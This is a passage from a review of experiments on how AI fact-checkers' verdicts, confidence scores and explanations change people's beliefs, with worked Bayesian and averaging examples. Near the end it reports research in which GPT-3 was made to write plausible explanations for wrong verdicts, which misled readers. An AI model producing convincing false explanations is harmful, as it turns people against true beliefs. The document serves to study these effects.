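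Epstein and colleagues asked 1,473 Americans how likely they would be to share 20 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, another saw a label on every false headline, and a third saw the label with an explanation of how AI and ordinary people's ratings had produced it. Both labels made people better at choosing true headlines over false ones to share, and adding the explanation may have helped a little more. The explanation made the labels seem more informative but didn't raise trust in them.

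A warning may, however, affect sharing and belief differently. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites one study in which fact-checkers' labels discouraged people from sharing false stories more effectively than AI labels did. In another, labels from fact-checkers, the public and algorithms were equally effective at making false information seem less accurate, at least to politically liberal readers. People may hesitate to share a story that fact-checkers have disputed, even if they believe it.

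## How the size of the score relates to the size of the opinion change

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, adding a percentage to a verdict made little difference to how much people changed their opinions on average. But that average includes both low-certainty and high-certainty scores, so a score of 97% could still change opinions much more than a score of 60%. How much more depends on how readers combine the score with what they already believe.

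### Three rules a reader might follow

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and a fact-checker then gives it a score. In the formulas below, $p_0$ is the reader's belief before seeing the score (here 30%), $s$ is the score, and $p_1$ is the reader's belief afterwards.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. A reader who follows it multiplies odds:

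$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times \frac{s/(1-s)}{b/(1-b)}$$

The last factor is the evidence ratio, which is how many times more likely the system's evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. It depends on the base rate $b$, the share of true claims among those the system checks, because the system starts from that rate before it looks at any evidence. If half the claims are true, the ratio equals the odds of the score, so a score of 85% gives 85/15, or about 5.7. The reader's prior odds are 30/70, or about 0.43. Multiplying the two gives odds of 2.43, or a belief of 71%.

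A reader who averages moves a fixed fraction $w$ of the distance from their belief to the score:

$$p_1 = p_0 + w\,(s - p_0)$$

With $w = 0.3$, a score of 85% moves the reader by 30% of the 55-point distance, to 46.5%.

The third kind of reader notices only which side of 50% the score is on, and shifts by the same amount $k$ every time (stopping at 0 or 100%):

$$p_1 = \begin{cases} p_0 + k & \text{if } s > 50\% \\ p_0 - k & \text{if } s < 50\% \end{cases}$$

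The table compares the three, with $k$ set at 9 points so that they agree in the first row.

| Belief before | Score | Bayes (base rate 50%) | Averaging ($w = 0.3$) | Verdict only ($k = 9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 30% | 85% | 71% | 46.5% | 39% |
| 30% | 97% | 93% | 50% | 39% |
| 90% | 60% | 93% | 81% | 99% |

An experiment that showed this reader only hesitant scores wouldn't reveal which rule they follow. The rules predict different beliefs when the scores are confident, and also in the last row, where someone who is already 90% sure sees a score of 60%. A Bayesian would treat the score as a little more evidence in favour, so their belief would rise to 93%. Averaging would lower it to 81%, because 60 is less than 90.

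Averaging isn't necessarily a mistake, because this form of Bayes' rule assumes that the system's evidence is independent of the reader's. If the reader is 90% sure because of two web pages, and the system gave its score after reading the same two pages, multiplying the odds counts the pages twice. If the system has seen everything the reader has and weighs it better, the reader should adopt the score, which is averaging with $w = 1$.

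The base rate matters just as much. If only 20% of submitted claims are true, a system that gives a claim 60% must have found good evidence for it. The ratio is then 6, and the reader who started at 30% should end at 72% instead of 39%. Few readers could work this out, since they would need to know the base rate.

A Bayesian reader may also doubt the score. A reader who suspects that claims scored 97% are true only 80% of the time should move from 30% to 63%, not to 93%. That suspicion is reasonable because some models are overconfident, so a weak response to a very high score doesn't prove that someone is averaging.

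### Weight of advice

Researchers who study how people use advice often summarise each response with the *weight of advice*, the fraction of the distance to the adviser's number that the person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{s - p_0}$$

The weight a reader gives the score is the change in their opinion divided by the gap between the score and their starting opinion. For a reader who averages, this weight is always $w$. For a Bayesian reader who starts at 30%, it is 0.30 after a score of 60%, 0.74 after 85% and 0.94 after 97%. A weight that rises with the score would therefore be evidence against averaging. For a Bayesian reader who starts at 90% and sees a score of 60%, the weight is −0.10, which looks like a rejection of the score even though the reader took it as support.

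The weight of advice is undefined when the score equals the prior, because the denominator is zero. If someone who is 70% sure sees a score of 70%, a Bayesian would become more confident (84%) and an averager would stay at 70%, but the measure can't distinguish them. When the score and the prior are merely close, small changes in opinion produce extreme values. Someone who goes from 68% to 74% after seeing 70% has a weight of 3, and if they end on 67% by accident, it is −0.5. A few such people can dominate an average. Dropping them doesn't solve the problem, because the people who agreed with the system from the start are the ones whose responses best separate the first two rules.

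### Averaging numbers and adding up words

Older research on advice suggests that people average numerical advice. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) compared numbers with words in eight studies with 7,334 participants. People tend to settle near the average of two advisers' numbers, but when both advisers call an event "likely", people are more inclined to conclude that it is "very likely".

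*Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) gives the example of a hypothetical stock. When two advisers each put the chance of a rise at 60 to 69%, most listeners also put it at 60 to 69%. When both advisers said a rise was "rather likely", many listeners thought it was "quite likely" or even "very likely". Likewise, when both said "rather unlikely", many listeners thought a rise was "quite unlikely".

If two forecasts of 60% rest on independent evidence and the prior odds are even, Bayes' rule combines them into 69%. So people moved in the Bayesian direction only when the forecasts were verbal, not when they were numerical. They probably weren't reasoning about evidence in either case. According to Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*, the researchers tested several explanations for the difference and found no strong support for any one of them. Strueder and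 Windschitl, psychologists at the University of Iowa, add that in past research, mostly with numerical forecasts, people often ignored whether their advisers' opinions were independent.

If readers treat their own belief and an AI's score like two advisers' forecasts, words and numbers could move them in opposite directions. Someone who is 90% sure of a claim might become surer after reading "probably true" and less sure after reading "60%". Treating the two like advisers' forecasts is a large assumption, because people usually give their own opinion more weight than a stranger's, and these studies were about forecasts, not claims that an AI had checked.

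### When more confidence persuades less

Wu and colleagues measured people's belief before and after an AI gave an answer with low, medium or high confidence. People moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after low-confidence answers, 15.6 after medium and 13.2 after high. Answers with more facts, statistics and sources also moved people further. Detailed answers with medium confidence therefore moved people furthest, but Wu and colleagues found no significant extra effect from combining the two.

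The answers in this experiment expressed confidence in words, not percentages, so the result doesn't show that a score of 75% persuades people more than one of 95%. Low-confidence answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure", and high-confidence answers contained phrases such as "Undoubtedly". Medium-confidence answers contained neither. "Medium" is a misleading name for them, because they were plain statements of fact, which usually sound quite confident. Hedging made the AI less persuasive, and insisting didn't seem to help.

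The drop from medium to high is also less certain than the rise from low to medium. Wu and colleagues compared medium and high confidence with low confidence, but not with each other. Judging by their coefficients, medium and high differ by about two standard errors for the less detailed answers, which is borderline. Only medium confidence produced significantly more reversals than low confidence. Since high confidence still moved people further on average than low confidence, part of its effect may have been to make people surer of what they already believed.

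People sometimes moved away from the AI's position, and this is where averaging and Bayesian updating make different predictions. A Bayesian who already agrees with the AI should never become less sure because the AI agrees hesitantly. Someone who averages may well do so. Movement away from the AI was more common after low-confidence answers (22.7% of responses) than after medium-confidence ones (17.6%), as averaging predicts. (The paper gives 45.1% for high confidence, but its counts imply about 17.5%.)

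However, Wu and colleagues don't report how many of these people initially agreed with the AI. Many had misunderstood its position. People moved away from that position in 75% of the cases where they had misunderstood it and 13% of the cases where they hadn't.

### Scores across the whole scale

Most experiments compare two or three levels of confidence, but *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) used a continuous scale. Each of 373 participants read ten personal accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident. A fictitious AI lie detector had rated each account on a slider from −50 (very confident that it was a lie) to +50 (very confident that it was truthful), and participants gave their own judgments on an identical slider. One group learned that the detector was 89% accurate and the other that it was 54% accurate, and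 the ratings each group saw were right about that often.

The gap between people's ratings and the accurate detector's grew with the detector's confidence, especially when it labelled an account a lie. Loconte and colleagues had expected the gap to shrink. They concluded that people reject highly confident accusations.

A larger opinion change doesn't by itself show that people gave the detector more weight, because the change also depends on how far the score is from their starting opinion. Suppose the slider is converted to a scale from 0 (certain lie) to 100 (certain truth), and someone starts at 65 and always moves halfway to the detector's score. A score of 45 would move them 10 points, to 55, and a score of 5 would move them 30 points, to 35.

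People's final ratings are more informative. Loconte and colleagues report only the average gaps, but adding each gap to the middle of its score band gives a good approximation:

| Detector's score | Final rating, detector said to be 54% accurate | Final rating, detector said to be 89% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 45 | 31 |
| 11–20 | 43 | 41 |
| 21–30 | 47 | 40 |
| 31–40 | 51 | 47 |
| 41–49 | 51 | 53 |
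| 51–59 | 61 | 63 |
| 60–69 | 65 | 69 |
| 70–79 | 64 | 71 |
| 80–89 | 72 | 76 |
| 90–100 | 72 | 80 |

Confident accusations did not seem to backfire, since the ratings in the top row are not clearly higher than those in the rows just below it. The most confident accusations produced the lowest ratings of all when the detector was accurate, and extra confidence made little difference at either end of the scale when it was inaccurate.

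A straight line through the ten averages has a slope of about 0.56 for the accurate detector and 0.37 for the inaccurate one. If people were averaging their initial opinion with the score, these slopes are $w$, the weight they gave the score. A Bayesian who started at 65 and took the scores at face value would respond far more strongly, ending at 9 after a score of 5 and at 97 after a score of 95.

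The verdict also seems to have had its own effect. Ratings rose by about 10 points in both groups from the 41–49 band to the 51–59 band, where the detector switches from "lie" to "truthful". The other steps between neighbouring bands were about as large in score, but ratings rose by an average of only 5 points with the accurate detector and 2 with the inaccurate one. People may therefore be combining the second and third rules, adjusting to the number but reacting most when it crosses 50%. Each average comes from only about 185 judgements, so the size of any one step is uncertain.

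Participants never rated an account before seeing the detector's score, so their ratings show their final beliefs, not how much those beliefs changed. The slider also started in the middle, which may have drawn answers towards 50 and made people look less responsive to the score than they were.

If the slopes are roughly right, people gave the bad detector too much weight and the good one too little. A detector that is right 54% of the time should get hardly any weight. The good one separated truthful accounts from lies with an AUROC of 0.90, but the people who used it reached only 0.76. People who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to give judgments further from its ratings.

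### Why "true" and "false" have different effects

Loconte and colleagues also found that people rated an account 19 points more truthful than the detector did when it indicated a lie, but only 5 points less truthful when it indicated the truth. The researchers suggest that people assume honesty by default and are wary of false accusations.

The default assumption may be enough to explain the difference. Under the averaging rule, people don't change their opinion when the score matches their belief, so the fitted lines give an estimate of their starting belief, about 66 for the accurate detector and 61 for the other. If people begin by thinking an account is probably truthful, scores that indicate a lie are further from their belief and would leave a larger gap even if people gave "lie" and "truthful" equal weight.

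An earlier experiment shows how much the starting point matters. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), 2,040 people each judged one statement about someone's weekend plans and earned a bonus if they were correct. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money. Some automatically saw a real classifier's verdict of "true" or "false", with no number. Of those who saw "true", 87% went along with it, but only 40% of those who saw "false" did.

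This looks like strong resistance to accusations. But when no algorithm was available, people called only 19% of statements lies. Compared with that, a verdict of "true" lowered the accusation rate by 6 points, to 13%, while an accusation raised it by 21 points, to 40%. The accusation changed more minds. Most of the people who "followed" the verdict "true" would have given the same answer without it. (The comparison assumes that people would have been about equally suspicious of both sets of statements, which is plausible because their unaided accuracy was no better than chance.)

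People who chose to pay five pence for the verdict behaved differently. They followed 85% of accusations and 94% of verdicts of "true", but the difference between these two rates was not significant. About a third of participants asked for a verdict when they had the option.

Park, Park and colleagues (2021), in *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, found that fact-checks contradicting people's initial view of a rumour moved believers more than disbelievers. They had 11,145 young Americans rate one of ten unproven rumours from −2 (definitely false) to +2 (definitely true), before and after a fact-check. People who initially disbelieved a rumour moved 0.59 points more after "Mostly True" than after no message. People who initially believed it moved 0.82 points more after "Mostly False" than after no message. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to disbelievers'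 reluctance to accept evidence against their view.

However, the disbelievers were also more certain. Before the fact-check, 28% of all participants chose "definitely false" and 5.7% chose "definitely true", so roughly half of the disbelievers chose the most extreme answer, compared with about a fifth of the believers. Wu and colleagues found that people with stronger initial beliefs moved less, so the disbelievers' greater certainty could explain the gap even if they had no special resistance to the word "true".

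### Verdicts in the middle

Park and colleagues also tested three verdicts that correspond roughly to a score of 50%, each shown with a small chart of how fact-checkers had voted. "Mixed Evidence" meant the votes covered the whole range from true to false, while "Divided Evidence" meant the votes were split between the extremes. "Lack of Evidence" meant there wasn't enough information to judge.

On average, people who saw "Mixed Evidence" or "Divided Evidence" ended with about the same belief as people who saw no verdict. "Lack of Evidence" lowered belief by 0.21 points on the five-point scale, almost as much as "Mostly False" did. So people took missing evidence as a reason to disbelieve a rumour, but disagreement among fact-checkers barely changed their average belief. The effect of a bare "50%" may therefore depend on whether the reader takes it to mean mixed evidence, divided evidence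 or a lack of evidence.

For a score of 50%, two of the three updating rules, Bayes' rule (with a base rate of 50%) and verdict-only reading, predict no change in opinion. The third, averaging, predicts that believers become less convinced and disbelievers less sceptical. These shifts would partly cancel out in an overall average such as this one.

Both believers and disbelievers moved towards the middle, and Park and colleagues conclude that fact-checks make views less extreme whatever their message. But people who saw no fact-check also moved towards the middle. Anyone who first picked the end of the scale can only repeat that answer or move inwards, so some of this movement would happen if people answered a little carelessly the second time.

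### When the percentage describes the whole system

*Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) tested two labels for a fact-checker's accuracy. In the main experiment, 1,072 Americans read a false claim that falling gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest violent crime rate in 50 years. They then saw an automated correction, followed by a statement that the fact-checker was either 97% or 67% accurate.

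People who read "97%" endorsed the false claim 0.51 points less on a scale from −3 to 3, which is about 8.5% of the scale's length. Suppose a reader is 70% sure of the claim and each system is equally accurate on true and false claims. By Bayes' rule, the verdict "false" should lower the reader's confidence to 53% if the system is 67% accurate and to 7% if it is 97% accurate, a difference of 47 points. If the reader instead treats the two verdicts as claim scores of 33% and 3%, averaging with $w = 0.3$ gives a difference of only 9 points.

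The averaging figure is very close to the result, but the match may be a coincidence because a rating of agreement isn't a probability. Many participants also seem to have doubted the percentages. Participants rated the "97%" system's reliability at 4.99 out of 7 and the "67%" system's at 4.53. A Bayesian who didn't believe the labels would also have changed their opinion only slightly.

Prior attitudes mattered more when the stated accuracy was low. Amaddio and colleagues combined people's views on gun control with their political ideology into a seven-point measure. The false claim supported gun control. For each point further in favour of gun control on this measure, endorsement of the claim after the correction was 0.43 points higher with the 67% system and 0.28 points higher with the 97% system. People with little trust in AI also relied more on their prior attitudes than people with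 a lot of trust in it.

This is what one would expect if people give their own views less weight when the evidence is stronger. People also judged the fact-checker by its answer. Supporters of gun control, who had more reason to dislike the correction, rated it as less reliable than opponents did. Amaddio and colleagues point out that this needn't be pure bias, because it can make sense for people who know something about guns and nothing about the fact-checker to judge it by what they know about guns.

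In a smaller study with 302 people, the same researchers asked how accurate participants expected the fact-checker to be. Answers averaged 70% but ranged from 0 to 100%. Readers therefore assume some level of accuracy even when a verdict comes without a percentage. Someone who already assumes that the system is right about 70% of the time learns little from a score of 70%, which may partly explain why adding a percentage to a verdict changes so little on average.

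People can respond to an accuracy label even when it gives them no reason to. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) summarises Lai and Tan's research on detecting deception, in which telling people the machine's accuracy increased their trust in its predictions even when the stated accuracy was 50%. With two possible answers, a machine that is right half the time does no better than random guessing. Its evidence ratio is 1, so by Bayes' rule its prediction should not change anyone's opinion.

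### Higher scores and changing sides

Individual scores affect whether people accept a system's output. Spillner and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust from case to case. The participants' decisions didn't improve, however, because they and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same cases.

A master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026), used a task closer to fact-checking. Seventy people judged 25 short news items as true or fake and rated their confidence, both before and after a stage in which most items came with an AI verdict. The verdict was shown with the model's estimated probability that it was correct, and sometimes with highlighted words to explain it. When the displayed score was one standard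 deviation higher, the odds that people ended up agreeing with the AI were 1.33 times as high. For someone otherwise equally likely to agree or disagree, that raises the chance of agreeing from 50% to 57%.

This is weak evidence about the effect of the score. Each news item had a fixed score, so items with high scores may have differed in other ways, for instance by being more obviously true or fake. Yao therefore doesn't interpret the result as causal. The sample was also small, and Yao recruited participants partly through personal networks.

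The thesis is more useful for its comparison group, which saw no AI output and answered again. That group changed sides on 3.1% of items, while people who saw an AI verdict changed sides on 19.9%, nearly always towards the AI. So being asked twice accounted for only a small part of the reversals, at least with these items.

### Why there is still no curve

To draw a curve of opinion change against score, researchers would need people's beliefs before and after, and scores at several levels. The experiments each lack something:

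| Experiment | What people saw | Levels | Belief in the claim measured beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Confidence in words | 3 | Yes |
| Loconte and colleagues | Score on a slider, plus system accuracy | 10 score bands, 2 accuracies | No |
| von Schenk and colleagues | Verdict without a number | 2 verdicts | No |
| Park and colleagues | Verdict in words with a chart | 5 | Yes |
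| Amaddio and colleagues | System accuracy | 2 | No, only related attitudes |
| Yao | Verdict with a score | 25 items, each with a fixed score | Yes |

An experiment with two score levels can show that a higher score has more effect, but not whether the effect grows steadily, speeds up or levels off. The chatbot experiment, which used 85% and 30%, also has this limitation. Words such as "Undoubtedly" don't help much either, because they don't correspond to an agreed percentage. Studies of accuracy labels measure how people respond to a system's reputation, which may be quite different from how they respond when the same system gives 60% confidence for one claim and 97% for the next.

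If a study doesn't measure people's prior opinions, shifts in opposite directions can cancel out unnoticed. For example, if everyone averages their prior with the score and gives the score a weight of $w = 0.3$, a score of 60% moves someone who starts at 30% up 9 points and someone who starts at 90% down 9 points.

Tang and colleagues came closest to a usable design. They used random scores and measured beliefs beforehand, but their regression seems to include people who never saw a score. Yao's data are public and record which side people took and how confident they were, so someone could convert them into beliefs from 0 to 100% and plot the changes against the scores. But each item had only one fixed score, so the plot couldn't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the item.

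Even a good curve could mislead if it showed only averages. Von Schenk and colleagues noticed that the results for people who saw the verdict automatically could be explained if the third who would have asked for it mostly obeyed it and the rest ignored it. Applied to accusations alone, this explanation predicts that 40% of people would accuse, and 40% did. Percentages could work the same way. If 30% of readers adopt a score of 85% and the other 70% stay at 30%, the average belief is 46.5%, the same as if every reader had moved 30% of the way to the score.

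## What happens when the score is wrong

A score can be too high for a false claim, such as that antibiotics cure the flu, or too low for a true one, such as that measles can kill. The first error may lead people to believe something false, and the second may lead them to give up a true belief. Both errors do more harm the more closely people follow the score, so a display that changes opinions helps only if its scores are usually right.

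### Equal opinion change, unequal results

Suppose a reader checks 100 claims and moves 10 points towards the tool's verdict every time. The table shows what happens with three tools.

| Verdicts that are right | Beliefs moved towards the truth | Beliefs moved away from it | Average opinion change | Net movement towards the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 of 100 | 85 | 15 | 10 points | 7 points |
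| 55 of 100 | 55 | 45 | 10 points | 1 point |
| 40 of 100 | 40 | 60 | 10 points | −2 points |

An experimenter who measured only opinion change would call the three tools equally effective. If $a$ is the share of right verdicts and $m$ is the opinion change, then

$$\text{net movement towards the truth} = m\,(2a - 1)$$

A more persuasive display (a larger $m$) increases the benefit of a good tool and the harm of a bad one.

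The scores matter as well as the verdicts. Suppose a tool gets 70 of 100 verdicts right and gives half of them a high score and half a low one, regardless of whether they are right. The reader moves 15 points after a high score and 5 after a low one, so the average move is still 10 points.

| | High-score verdicts that are right | Low-score verdicts that are right | Net movement towards the truth |
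|---|---|---|---|
| Scores separate right from wrong | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 6 points |
| Scores mean nothing | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 4 points |
| Scores point the wrong way | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 2 points |

The tool's accuracy and the average opinion change are the same in every row. Good scores help because they make people change their opinions more when the tool is right than when it is wrong.

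### Confidence that points the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with its confidence and could change their own answer. The confidence appeared as an Italian phrase for "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, not as a percentage.

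The AI was scripted to answer 10 of the 20 puzzles correctly. On 8 puzzles, its confidence was what the researchers call calibrated, meaning it gave a right answer with high confidence or a wrong one with low confidence. On 7, it was miscalibrated, either overconfident (wrong with high confidence) or underconfident (right with low confidence). It expressed medium confidence on the other 5.

| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
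|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the AI's answer | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 47% | 25% |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Usefulness of the advice (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

Appropriate reliance is the share of cases in which people used the advice well, for example by adopting a right answer or resisting a wrong one. Automation bias is how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, divided by how often they kept it. Conservatism bias is how often people kept a wrong answer, divided by how often they accepted the AI's right one. A value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the good decision, so people mostly ignored the AI when it was right but showed low confidence.

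The gap in accuracy is large, but recalibrating a real system would probably achieve much less. When a perfectly calibrated system gives answers a score of 85%, about 15 in every 100 are wrong, but the AI in this experiment made no confident mistakes on its "calibrated" puzzles. The experiment therefore compared confidence that always correctly indicated whether an answer was right with confidence that always indicated the opposite. The two sets also contained different puzzles in a fixed order, which Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the results.

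They suggest that people sensed the miscalibration, because they rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful. But people also rated high-confidence advice as much more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 versus 1.87). If the calibrated set contained a larger share of high-confidence advice, that could explain its higher rating.

In an earlier study that used percentages, most people did not notice when the percentages were wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to choose which of three cities a photo showed, before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

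| Average stated confidence | How often people adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of 10 points in either direction reduced the benefit to people by roughly 40%. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem. Trust in the AI didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed that two of the three displays were misleading.

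### From puzzles to public claims

Experiments with puzzles and city photos probably exaggerate how much a wrong score would influence people judging public claims. Few people have strong feelings about the answer to a logic puzzle. In a pilot study for the puzzle experiment, people got only about 26% right, when guessing would give 20%, so they had good reason to follow an AI. People reading a claim about gun control or vaccines often start with a firm opinion, and they can look for evidence.

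Puzzles are easier for readers than news in another respect. Readers who see the right answer to a puzzle can often work out why it is right, but they can rarely confirm a news claim just by thinking about it.

In the windmill experiment by Warren and colleagues, people relied more on predictions with high certainty, although these were right no more often than the others. This suggests that the basic pattern also holds for real claims. But people could see the evidence with one click, and they declined to use most of the wrong predictions.

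### Wrong verdicts with good reasons

A wrong verdict can do more damage when a plausible explanation comes with it, as in the health study where such explanations turned majorities against true beliefs. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested this on news headlines with 589 Americans. (The 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, gives 1,192 participants because it also counts people who rated trivia.)

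Participants rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", and the other also saw an explanation. The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, write the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is TRUE because...", even for false headlines. GPT-3 supported a false headline about a Planned Parenthood event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a nationwide bus tour.

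People rated false headlines 0.71 points higher after a wrong verdict than after a right one, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32 points. For true headlines, the paper reports that a wrong verdict lowered ratings by 1.72 points and a deceptive explanation lowered them by a further 0.72. These reductions may be overstated, because the analysis includes interaction terms. If both figures are interaction terms, the increases for false headlines have to be subtracted from them, which leaves reductions of about 1.0 and 0.4 points.

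Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest this is because false explanations are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that when the AI agrees with people who already lean toward the correct answer, their ratings have less room to change.

Scoring high on a test of reflective thinking didn't protect people from being misled, and those who said they knew more about the topic believed false headlines slightly more when the explanations were deceptive. People found false headlines less believable when the explanation didn't logically support the verdict. Those who trusted AI more were more swayed by wrong verdicts, but the extra effect of an explanation didn't depend on trust.

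In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues similarly found, in experiments with 80 people, that a language model's explanations helped people check claims except when the explanations were convincingly wrong. None of this research tested a percentage. But many displays combine a score with reasons, and a persuasive reason could make readers less likely to question a wrong score.

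### Two early fact-checkers

In an experiment first posted in 2023, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested fact-checks written by ChatGPT 3.5. Its verdicts on 40 political headlines were very uneven:

| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| False | 4 | 18 |
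| Unsure | 13 | 2 |

The researchers compared 247 people who saw these fact-checks with 241 who saw only the headlines. For the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false, the share of people who believed them was 12.75 percentage points lower with the fact-checks. For the two false headlines it was unsure about, the share was 9.12 points higher. The second result comes from only two headlines, but it suggests that expressing doubt can do harm.

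The wording of ChatGPT's unsure answers may explain this. ChatGPT often replied that the headline was possible but that it had no information about it. Someone who would otherwise have dismissed the headline might take that as mild support. In the experiment on rumours, by contrast, a verdict of "Lack of Evidence" made people believe the rumours less.

Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. ChatGPT had recognised 90% of the false headlines but confirmed only three of the true ones. Fact-checks written by people, which DeVerna and colleagues tested a year later, improved people's ability to tell them apart by 18 points, mainly by raising belief in true headlines.

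Tafur and Sarkar (2023), in *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection*, gave 40 people a simulated detector that was right 70% of the time and showed verdicts without percentages. Each person judged 20 short articles with the detector's verdicts and 20 without.

| | Fake articles judged correctly | Real articles judged correctly | All articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 63.0% | 58.0% | 60.5% |
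| Correct verdict | 85.7% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Wrong verdict | 50.8% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
| All verdicts | 75.3% | 60.8% | 68.0% |

The detector helped overall because it was right more often than wrong. If people reacted to its verdicts the same way regardless of its accuracy, it would stop helping once its accuracy fell to about 49%, close to the 50% in the invented example. People's accuracy fell by 24 points when the detector called a real article fake, and by 12 points when it called a fake article real.

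Calling true news false could also be the more common error in practice, since most of the news people read is true. Suppose 90 of 100 claims are true, and a detector is right 90% of the time on both true and false claims. It will label 9 of the 10 false claims "false", but also 9 of the 90 true ones, so half of its "false" verdicts will be wrong.

### What has changed in the models

In PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna calls the version of ChatGPT in the experiment "now outdated". DeVerna and colleagues suspected that it gave uncertain verdicts on many true headlines because they were too recent to be in its training data, and recommended adding live search. Newer AI fact-checkers have live search, and Yang's correctly judged nearly all the claims it was given.

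Misleading claims remain harder to check than accurate ones. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes an AI tool for checking articles based on data. Its verdicts matched the researchers' on 44 of 45 accurate claims but only 12 of 29 misleading ones, most of which it called verified. Participants did slightly better on the misleading claims, getting 15 right. The tool also never flagged the one claim that the researchers considered unverifiable. ChatGPT 3.5, by contrast, had mostly failed to confirm true claims.

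AI systems are also still poor at recognising when the evidence is missing or mixed, which is when a confident score would be most misleading. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that in a competition on real-world claims, no system scored above 0.1 on the two categories for insufficient and conflicting evidence.

### Whether to show an untested number

It may be safest to show a percentage only after measuring its calibration. The city-photo experiment supports this, since people gained most from calibrated percentages and seldom noticed that the others were wrong. *Engaging with AI* (2025) also found that showing an AI's confidence helped people follow the AI's advice when it was right and resist it when it was wrong.

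A score can be well calibrated on one task and poorly calibrated on another, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results on portraits and financial documents showed. So a developer would have to test the score on the kinds of claims users submit, and repeat the test whenever the model changed. A strict version of this rule would keep many tools from ever showing a score.

Coarse bands such as "high", "medium" and "low" don't need to be as precise as percentages. If answers marked 85% are right 78% of the time, the percentage is wrong, but a band covering 75 to 95% is still accurate. Fregosi and colleagues chose words partly because people don't agree on what percentages mean. Some studies treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. In the chatbot experiment, people also trusted labels slightly more than percentages. But bands can't correct a score that is high for a wrong answer or low for a right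 one. In the puzzle experiment, which used bands, people still followed wrong answers marked as high confidence.

A tool could leave out the percentage without losing much if people get little from it. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, a single percentage had almost no effect on people's decisions, and in the chatbot experiment, Warren and colleagues found that showing an indicator often worked no better than showing none. A tool could show its evidence instead. Earlier research cited in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* found that passages from sources were a safer aid than a model's explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes that people and the AI judge separately, and that the system then combine the two judgements. That could help an organisation that has to reach a decision, but it is less useful to someone who only wants to know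 whether a claim is true.

A verdict without a number can also mislead, because people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when they see no sign of its confidence.

The main argument for always showing the number is that a system arguably shouldn't hide an estimate of its own uncertainty. Several people in the chatbot interviews valued this openness. One said that after a low-confidence error, "at least I understood that it was low confidence". Even a badly calibrated number can be useful if higher scores tend to go with better answers, as they did for the model that worked on open conjectures.

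Readers can't tell whether a number is useful or meaningless, and an exact figure may give the false impression that someone has checked. A disclaimer may not solve this. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people's trust in advice averaged 3.94 out of 5 and stayed high whichever disclaimer they saw.

More forceful disclosure can make people reject correct advice. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on its answers during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. But they also trusted its predictions less, although these were as accurate as before. They rejected more of its correct advice and did no better overall. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging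 made people accept fewer of an AI's answers but did not make the people more accurate.

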